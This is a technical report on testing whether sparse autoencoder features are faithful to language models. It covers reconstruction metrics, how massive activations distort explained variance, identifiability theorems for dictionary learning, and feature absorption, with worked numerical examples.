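# Testing whether extracted features are faithful to a language model: reconstruction loss, correlation measures and their limits

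## What extracted features are and what it means for them to be faithful

Feature extraction is a family of methods for breaking the internal activity of a neural network into parts that a person can study one at a time. In a large language model, researchers hope that each part stands for one property of the text, such as "this is Arabic script" or "this is a DNA sequence", and that the model itself uses that property. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the model's internal activity. An SAE always returns some set of parts, and the question of faithfulness is whether those parts belong to the model or are products of the method.

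### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

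h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is any vector that researchers read out from the model while it processes a token, whether from the residual stream or from inside an MLP. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token.

Neurons are the obvious parts to study, because an MLP applies a simple nonlinear function to each of its internal numbers (its neurons) separately, which gives each one its own role in the computation. The residual stream has no such special coordinates, because one could rotate all its vectors, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and have the same model. Yet many neurons are hard to describe briefly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English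 dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a far larger number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference is less of a problem when features are rarely active, because overlapping ones then seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were often active,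 but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when they were rare.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training would produce a polysemantic neuron without superposition.

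The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and advised against committing to one too early. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. They note counterexamples to the common assumption that every feature is a single direction. Many papers also call the units of an SAE "features", which assumes that these units match what the model represents. In this report, "feature" means a property the model itself represents, usually assumed to be a direction, and "latent" means one unit of an SAE.

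### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation x and tries to rebuild it from a few latents out of many. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score per latent. A sparsity rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that latent's decoder direction, a fixed vector, and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

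x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the latents' activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. The basic training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nothing in this loss refers to the model's output or to any human label.

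For example, suppose an SAE with four latents receives the activation x = (3, 0.2, 2). Its decoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder uses the same directions, and the decoder bias is zero. The raw scores are then 3, 0.2, 2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.96. Latent 4 gets a high score mainly because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1, which is an example of interference. Adding encoder biases of 0, −0.5, 0 and −2 changes the scores to 3, −0.3, 2 and −0.04, and replacing negative numbers with zero gives z = (3, 0, 2, 0). L0, the number of active latents, is therefore 2. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2). The squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 2) = 0.05, so the total loss is 0.09.

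The penalty has a side effect. The loss in this example falls slightly if latent 1 outputs 2.995 instead of 3, because the saving on the penalty exceeds the added error. Gao and colleagues describe this as a bias that shrinks all active latents toward zero, and avoiding it is one reason they replaced the penalty with a hard limit. The main variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity; the first four descriptions here follow Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*:

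- A ReLU SAE replaces negative scores by zero and relies on the penalty λ‖z‖₁ to keep the number of active latents low.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores for each token and zeroes the rest.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so that one token may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each latent, zeroes scores below it and passes higher ones through unchanged.
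- A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each of them to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders, which have the same layout as sparse autoencoders but take an MLP's input and predict that MLP's output.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

To say that a latent matches something, researchers need a measure of likeness, and two are in general use. Cosine similarity compares two directions u and v:

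cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The decoder directions of latents 1 and 4 above, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which stays the same if the second is stretched to (3, 4, 0).

Pearson correlation compares two series of values, for instance a latent's activations a on a run of tokens and the activations b that somebody's explanation of the latent predicts:

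r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the averages. Suppose the latent's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2, 4 and the predictions are 0, 1, 2, 3. The numerator is 7, the denominator is √(11 × 5) ≈ 7.42, and r ≈ 0.94. Doubling every prediction, or adding ten to each, leaves r where it was. Bricken and colleagues used the measure on a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script: over 40 million tokens its activations had a correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic text.

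Pearson correlation and cosine similarity can give very different results for the same pair of latents. If two features always occur together with proportional strengths, the activations of their latents will have a Pearson correlation of 1, even if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.

### Four claims under one word

When a paper calls an SAE faithful, it may be making any of four claims:

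- Reconstruction fidelity: x̂ is close to x. Papers often report it as explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces.
- Behavioural fidelity: the model makes the same predictions when x̂ takes the place of x partway through its computation. The usual summary is loss recovered, the share of prediction quality that survives the swap relative to deleting the activation.
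- Feature recovery: the latents' directions match the features the model has.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the latents take part in the computation as the model performs it.

The worked example shows that reconstruction error doesn't determine how much a reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The squared error of the reconstruction (3, 0, 2) is only 0.3% of x's squared length, but if the later layers use only the middle number, the predictions change because that number is lost. In that case, a reconstruction of (0, 0.2, 0) would leave the predictions exactly as they were, despite losing almost the whole vector.

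An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and leave the model's behaviour unchanged without recovering the model's features. For example, a model might have a feature for red along (1, 0) and a feature for square along (0, 1), while the SAE has a latent along (0.71, 0.71) that fires on red squares. That latent alone reconstructs the activation (1, 1) exactly, so the model receives an identical vector and behaves identically. Yet the latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either feature. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case, in which an SAE with infinitely many latents and one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure worth studying. Conversely, an SAE can recover the features and still reconstruct activations badly. If its decoder directions were exactly the model's features but all its activations were halved, the directions would still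 match. With no decoder bias, however, every reconstruction would have half its proper length, and the model's predictions would probably suffer.

Mechanistic faithfulness is easiest to lose with transcoders, because they replace a step of computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training inputs were random, except that one point, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up 5% of them. The transcoder memorised this point, developing a latent that fires on it and outputs the whole answer, although the network has no such special case. Low error on the training data does not reveal this difference, and the two could give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn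 Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a small logical network, where the transcoder replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced matching outputs.

A latent may also play a real part in the model's computation even if its dictionary is poor by every other standard. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the latent corresponds to something the model uses. But a dictionary containing only that latent would reconstruct almost nothing, ruin the model's predictions on most text and miss nearly all of the model's features.

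Researchers disagree about how much each claim matters. In a note he labels preliminary, Olah argues that if the goal is only to describe what activations contain, any set of latents is valid, if perhaps clumsy, as long as each latent has one meaning and together they account for the activations. He thinks the serious danger starts when researchers use the latents to explain computation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They treat alignment between decoder directions and the model's own feature directions as the basic premise of SAEs, and count a lack of alignment as a failure at the SAE's core objective. Olah's standard may be enough for a rough inventory of what a layer holds, but it is too weak to support the claim that the model has a given feature, since the red-square latent would pass it.

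### Faithful is not the same as interpretable

Interpretability is whether a person can understand a latent. Researchers often estimate it with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a written explanation of the latent to predict where it fires. None of the four claims guarantees interpretability. If a layer's own neurons were used as the dictionary, the reconstruction would be exact, the model's behaviour would not change, and the neurons would be part of the computation, but the neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would still be baffling. A model might also represent a property for which people have no concept, in which case a latent could match the property correctly and nobody would understand it.

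The opposite case, a latent that is easy to interpret but unfaithful, is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for a success. The memorising latent in Olah's transcoder is simple to describe ("fires on this one point") but corresponds to nothing in the network. Bricken and colleagues worry more broadly that, because an SAE learns only from activations, its latents could in theory represent structure in the training text that is irrelevant to what the network does. Such latents would still be easy to interpret, since people readily recognise patterns in text. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested how their latents affect the model's output, which the SAE had never seen in training.

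### Why nobody can check directly

If the model's features were known, feature recovery would be simple to measure. For each true feature direction fᵢ one would find the closest decoder direction dⱼ, as Korznikov and colleagues do on artificial data:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Nobody can specify fᵢ for a language model, because training sets the weights but doesn't produce a list of features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason researchers train SAEs to optimize proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. A list written by people wouldn't solve the problem, because it would contain the concepts people expect to find, and the model may divide text up differently.

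Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of SAE quality, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but reported finding none that was satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the data through the autoencoder. It could favour SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once over sparser ones, and it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they combined inspecting latents by hand, counting how often each one fires, checking reconstruction loss, and running experiments on toy models whose features they had chosen.

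## How reconstruction error is measured and what the average hides

Reconstruction loss has become the main measure that researchers report from the checks that Bricken and colleagues combined. Karvonen and colleagues observe that most work on improving SAEs mainly measures whether reconstruction gets better at a given sparsity. Reconstruction loss averages the errors on many thousands of tokens, and a few very large activations can outweigh everything else in that average.

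### Mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, averaged over tokens:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

The MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and reconstruction were ten times larger, the MSE would be a hundred times larger, so it is a poor way to compare SAEs across models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 and on Pythia-1.4B, from a family of small open models. Their figures imply an MSE of about 570 for GPT-2 and 380 for Pythia-1.4B, which makes the GPT-2 SAE look worse.

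The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the dependence on scale. It divides the MSE by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always returns the mean activation x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. Values above 1 are possible. Explained variance is 1 − FVU. The GPT-2 SAE does better on this measure, leaving 0.44% of the variance unexplained compared with 0.86% for the Pythia-1.4B SAE.

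Reconstruction cosine similarity is the cosine between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, averaged over tokens. For x = (3, 0.2, 2) and x̂ = (3, 0, 2), it is 0.998. Because cosine ignores length, a reconstruction that halves every entry of x, (1.5, 0.1, 1), has a cosine of 1 despite a squared error of 3.26. Cosine is also high when all activations share a large common component and the reconstruction returns only that component, which gives a value near 1 on every token. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between a model's representations of words in context.

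Two formulas go by the name of explained variance. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, use the one above, which counts the squared size of the error. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the variance of the error in each dimension j:

explained variance = 1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

Variance measures spread around an average, so this version ignores any error that is the same on every token. If e is the error x − x̂ and ē its average over tokens, then

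mean of ‖e‖² = Σⱼ Var(eⱼ) + ‖ē‖²

and the two scores differ by ‖ē‖² divided by the total variance. Suppose the total variance is 10 and the reconstruction is perfect except for a constant shift with a squared length of 5. The formula with the variance of the error gives 100%, and the formula with its squared size gives 50%.

The gap should be small on the SAE's own training data. If the decoder bias only enters the SAE at the output, the reconstruction loss reaches its minimum only when the average error is zero. The gap can be larger when researchers test the SAE on a different kind of text or prepare the activations differently than in training. The squared-size formula is safer because it counts the constant offset, which the later layers of the model would also receive.

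### Choices that move the score

Even with the same formula, the result depends on which tokens go into the average. Delisle and Tan scored a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on text cut into chunks of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance with chunks of 128 tokens, 93.7% with 512 and 88.1% with 2,049. The first token of a chunk often has a far larger activation than the others, and first tokens make up a larger share of the text when chunks are short.

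The effect can be much bigger. Qwen Scope is a public set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Its developers removed extremely large activations before training the SAEs. When Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs on all tokens at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, its FVU was 1.02, slightly worse than always returning the mean. When they excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the FVU fell to 0.24.

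Normalisation is another way to limit the influence of such tokens. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before training, so that all tokens carry similar weight. Without this step, a token ten times as far from the mean as another contributes a hundred times as much to the variance the SAE has to explain. Scores on rescaled and raw activations therefore weight tokens differently and are not directly comparable.

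The score also depends on whether one adds up the errors over the dataset and divides once, as in the FVU formula, or computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios. For example, an SAE might make a squared error of 30 on each of ten tokens, nine with a squared distance of 100 from the mean and one with a squared distance of 4,100. The dataset-wide FVU is 300 / 5,000, so the SAE explains 94% of the variance. The per-token ratios are 0.3 for nine tokens and about 0.007 for the tenth, which average to 0.27, or 73% explained. However, a token very close to the mean can distort the per-token average, because its tiny denominator can produce an enormous ratio.

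### The sparsity-reconstruction curve

Allowing more latents to be active nearly always lowers the error, so an error figure means little without its L0. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs leave 0.83% of the variance unexplained with 32 active latents, 0.68% with 64 and 0.51% with 128. Plotting such pairs gives a sparsity-reconstruction curve for one SAE design. A second design is a Pareto improvement if it has lower error at every level of sparsity. The two designs must also have the same dictionary size, because doubling the number of latents while keeping 64 active lowered the unexplained variance from 0.68% to 0.59%.

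The vertical axis may show MSE, explained variance or loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues used loss recovered to compare seven designs on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents each. Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly, with BatchTopK first, TopK second, Matryoshka fifth and the original ReLU design last. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared. They therefore advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 instead of comparing two designs at a single L0.

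The curve became the standard comparison largely because there was no better one. Both of its axes come directly from what an SAE is trained to do, and neither needs labelled concepts or a second model as judge. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the other tests each covered one aspect of quality, and automated interpretability scores often failed to distinguish between designs. Papers proposing new designs therefore led with the curve, and their interpretability results were often inconclusive or secondary.

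In *Aligned Training*, a typical case, Brzozowski and Chung force each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have an inner product of exactly 1. Their main evidence on reconstruction is a Pareto improvement on two models, with three dictionary sizes and four strengths of the sparsity penalty. Results were mixed when they combined their method with p-annealing, which gradually changes the penalty during training so that it comes closer to counting active latents. The combination explained more variance than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, but p-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the model's prediction quality at the sparsest settings. Which design is better can therefore depend on which measure of fidelity is used.

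Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that small gains on it need not mean better representations.

### How one direction can dominate the average

FVU weights each direction in activation space by its share of the variance. This is harmless if the variance is spread widely, but in many language models most of it lies along a single direction. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the activations vary most, and w1 is its share of the total variance.

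Any error e splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The total variance V splits in the same way into V_PC1 and V_rest. Dividing the error by V gives

FVU_total = (mean of ‖e_PC1‖²) / V + (mean of ‖e_rest‖²) / V

Multiplying and dividing the first term by V_PC1, and the second by V_rest, turns this into

FVU_total = w1 · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1) · FVU_content

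where FVU_content is the fraction of variance unexplained once PC1 is set aside. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance".

Suppose that PC1 carries 90% of the variance (w1 = 0.9), and that an SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses half of the remaining variance. Then FVU_total = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the SAE explains 95% of the variance. Each activation's position along PC1 alone would already explain 90%, so everything else the SAE reconstructs adds five percentage points.

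When the error along PC1 is negligible, the formula shortens to

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w1)

The reported error then understates the content error by a factor of 10 if w1 is 0.9 and by a factor of 1,000 if w1 is 0.999.

### Massive activations in real models

Values of w1 above 0.9 are common because of massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. A model's early MLPs write these values into the residual stream. Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that they can be nearly the same whatever the input, and that they turn the tokens that carry them into attention sinks, which other tokens attend to regardless of their meaning. The pattern comes from training. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for about 5% of the variance at the input and about 93% four layers later, whereas in untrained copies of the model it stays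 near 4 or 5% throughout.

They studied ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model they collected 5 million activations from the output of the middle layer, using Wikipedia text in pieces of at most 128 tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, then scored nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of test text. Six of the nine are shown here:

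| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 890 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

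The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has the best headline score in the table and the worst reconstruction outside PC1. The SAE for Gemma-2-9B has the worst headline score but misses less of the content than those for Qwen, Llama and Pythia-1.4B. The shortened formula predicted the ratio in the last column to within 0.2% for all nine models.

The average also hides which tokens the SAE handles badly. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions that overlapped with PC1, which left almost none for the rest of the vector. These tokens are only 1.9% of the total in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by Delisle and Tan's figures they account for about a quarter of the error outside PC1. (The same latents are the ones most likely to differ between training runs, and Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training and add it back afterwards.)

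Both models' predictions depend on PC1, but that may not justify its large weight in the reconstruction score. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coefficient at its overall average, the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for each token's position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.60. Llama's predictions therefore use hardly any information from PC1 about what the text says, so reproducing PC1 is a weak reason to give an SAE 97% of its score. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 must carry something more than position, because the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and still reached 4.44 with the average by position.

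The factor of 890 is extreme, partly because of the experimental setup. Short texts contain a high proportion of first tokens, which raises PC1's share. Training also used only 5 million activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, so longer training might have reduced the content error. SAEs released by other groups show a milder effect. Across 12 SAEs for Gemma-3-1B from Google's Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was about 2.1. One of them, at layer 13, leaves 12.4% of the total variance and 27.4% of the content variance unexplained. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05. Normalisation explains the low ratio for at least the GPT-2 SAEs. The same GPT-2 dictionary had a ratio of 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 on the original scale.

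Leaving out the first token is the simplest countermeasure, but whether it works depends on the model. It cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B it only falls from 96% to 92%. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the special marker that normally opens its input, PC1 still held 91% of the variance after they excluded the first token. Anyone who reports explained variance should therefore measure w1 on the same tokens used to compute the score.

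### The case for measuring reconstruction

Reconstruction error remains worth reporting. It is easy to compute, because it requires only the SAE and stored activations. It was also stable across five GPT-2 SAEs with different random starting weights, where content FVU averaged 0.1394 with a standard deviation of 0.0003. A difference of one percentage point between two designs on GPT-2 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though the spread was larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, at about 0.008.

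A faithful dictionary also almost always has low error, because an account of the model built from x̂ will usually miss whatever x̂ leaves out of x. The exception is an error of scale, as in the SAE with halved activations, which doubling would fix. Such errors are easy to detect, and a large error that remains after rescaling means that x̂ is missing something.

Outside PC1, the measure also distinguishes SAEs from cruder compression. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with a version of principal component analysis that picks the best 64 components for each token. On GPT-2, this method left 36% of the content variance unexplained, compared with 14% for the SAE. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 47% and 32%.

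Massive activations distort comparisons between SAEs on the same layer less than they distort the absolute score. If two SAEs both reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, w1 is the same for both, and total FVU ranks them in the same order as content FVU. The sparsity-reconstruction curve still orders the designs correctly, although large differences in content FVU appear only in the third or fourth decimal place of total FVU.

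The ranking can fail when one of the SAEs treats PC1 differently. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B on whitened activations, rescaled to make the variance more even across directions. The whitened SAE's content error was 39% lower than the standard SAE's, but its total error was 2.4 times as high because it reconstructed PC1 less accurately. The whitened SAE is much worse by total FVU, but Qwen predicted text better with its reconstructions, at a loss of 2.46 against 2.50. On GPT-2, whitening lowered content error only slightly and raised total error, and the model's predictions got worse.

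## Why low reconstruction error does not determine the features

Even an SAE that reconstructed every activation exactly could have the wrong latents, as in the red-square example, because many different dictionaries give the same reconstructions. Mathematicians studied this problem, called dictionary learning, before anyone trained SAEs on language models. They proved that sparsity can determine the true directions, but only under conditions that language-model activations probably don't meet.

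### Many dictionaries fit the same data

Put the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the latents' activations as the columns of a matrix Z. Leaving out the bias, perfect reconstruction means X = DZ, where the columns of D are the decoder directions. For any invertible matrix M,

X = DZ = (DM⁻¹)(MZ)

so the dictionary DM⁻¹ with the codes MZ reconstructs the data just as well. (A code is the list of latent activations for one token.) There are infinitely many such matrices M, and the reconstruction error is the same for all of them because it depends only on the product.

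Some of this freedom is harmless. Reordering the latents, or flipping the sign of a direction along with its activations, leaves the features the same. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) gives every direction a length of 1 to fix the scale, and counts a dictionary as recovered if it matches the true one except for order and sign. The harmful changes are those that mix directions together, such as rotations.

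A sparsity penalty can rule out rival dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, but not if the true features occur together too often. Suppose the true features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a rotated dictionary has the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Suppose also that feature activations can be negative, as in the classical theory, and that the penalty is the sum of their absolute values. A token with one feature at strength 1 has a penalty of 1 with the true dictionary and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with the rotated one. A token with both features at strength 1 has a penalty of 2 with the true dictionary and 1.41 with the rotated one, because it lies exactly along a rotated direction. If a share q of the active tokens have both features, the average penalties are 1 + q and 1.41, so the true dictionary has the lower penalty when q is below 0.41 and the rotated one does when q is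 above it.

### When recovery is provable

Gribonval and Schnass considered all dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly and looked for the one with the lowest total sparsity penalty. They assumed that each feature is active independently of the others, with a strength drawn from a bell curve, and that the true directions are close to right angles with one another. Under these assumptions, the true dictionary of K directions is very likely to be a local minimum of the penalty once the number of training vectors reaches about a constant times K log K. For 768 directions, K log K is only about 5,100. However, a local minimum only rules out improvement through small changes to the dictionary. A very different dictionary might have a lower penalty, and training might find that one instead. The result also requires exactly as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

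When a dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, the same activation can have several exact codes even if the dictionary is fixed. The four-latent dictionary from the first worked example had the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 0.2, 2) can be reconstructed from latents 1, 2 and 3 at strengths 3, 0.2 and 2, or from latents 1, 3 and 4 at strengths 2.85, 2 and 0.25. Both codes are exact and use three latents. The activations sum to 5.2 in the first code and 5.1 in the second, so the usual penalty is slightly lower for the code with the overlapping latent.

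Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the spark condition to exclude such cases. A dictionary satisfies this condition at sparsity k if no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same vector. They adapt a theorem that if two dictionaries both satisfy the condition and both reconstruct a suitable set of activations exactly, with at most k latents active for each, then the dictionaries are identical up to order and scale. So if one dictionary consists of the model's true features, an SAE that learns the other has found those features.

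The theorem requires a lot of data. With n latents, the suitable set contains k × C(n, k)² activations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. That is 940,800 activations for 16 latents with 3 active. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, a modest size for an SAE, it is a 195-digit number. Less data may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE pushes it towards the theorem's conditions, because the design fixes the number of active latents and training reduces the error. But the theorem requires zero error, and most of Delisle and Tan's SAEs had errors far from zero outside PC1.

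Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that tolerates some error. Besides low error, it requires that:

- the directions active on any two tokens, taken together, are close to right angles with one another;
- for every latent, some pairs of tokens share that latent and no other;
- the strengths of the active latents vary enough from token to token.

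Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, and the remaining difference goes to zero as the error does. Nelson and colleagues treat such agreement as a prerequisite for finding the model's true features, since two conflicting dictionaries can't both be right. But agreement doesn't show that the features are correct, because two SAEs could both learn the same wrong ones.

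*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown and may exceed the number of dimensions. It requires a limit on how many features one data point can contain, and it identifies the minimal set of features behind the data. That set would differ from the model's own set if the model represents some properties redundantly.

### Conditions that language models probably break

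Theorems about feature recovery require different amounts of sparsity, and some require more than language models are likely to have. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE with no biases and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They prove full recovery in the limit where almost no token has more than one active feature. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 range that starts at 20, which suggests that real activations are far from this limit.

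An example from Cui and colleagues shows how an SAE can get feature strengths wrong when several features are active. Feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 2 along (0, 1) and feature 3 along (0, −1), with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Features 2 and 3 mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect and all three decoder directions are correct, but feature 2, the strongest, appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 appears inactive. No other method could do better here, because the activation contains only the difference between features 2 and 3. The arrangement is extreme, and training would put pressure against it in a model that often needed both features at once.

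Recovery also requires at least as many latents as features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a finding about an SAE with 34 million latents trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. An SAE with too few latents has to leave features out or combine them. This is most likely to happen to rare features, because common patterns contribute most to the average error.

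Reconstruction error can also be low when the assumption that each feature is a single direction is wrong. Suppose a model represents some cyclical property as a point on a circle, with all positions equally common. An SAE with 16 latents spaced evenly around the circle, only one active at a time, would explain 98.7% of the variance. Rotating all 16 directions by the same angle would leave the score unchanged. The SAE would seem to have found 16 features where the model has one, and their directions would be arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs in general as covering curved surfaces with flat patches.

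Independence between features is the least plausible assumption for text, where topics, grammar and style constantly occur together. An SAE that is allowed too few latents per token can merge correlated features into one latent. Many concepts also form hierarchies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of "golden retriever", which implies "dog", which implies "animal". A hierarchy lets an SAE reach a lower training loss by learning the wrong latents, even if every feature is a single direction and the SAE has enough latents to represent each one.

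### Feature absorption

Suppose a parent feature is present on 10% of tokens and a child feature on 2%, always together with the parent. A faithful SAE has one latent for each feature. But the child's latent could also include the parent's direction. It would then add both directions to the reconstruction whenever it fires, and the parent's latent could stay off on those tokens. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption.

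| Token | Share of tokens | Active latents, honest SAE | Active latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent without child | 8% | parent | parent |
| Parent with child | 2% | parent and child | child |
| Neither | 90% | none | none |
| L0 from these two latents | | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption lowers L0 from 0.12 to 0.10. The parent's latent now misses 20% of its feature's occurrences. The usual similarity measures remain high despite these misses. The latent's decoder direction still has a cosine similarity of 1 with the parent feature, and its activations have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the feature's presence. The child's latent fires on exactly the right tokens, but its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the child feature.

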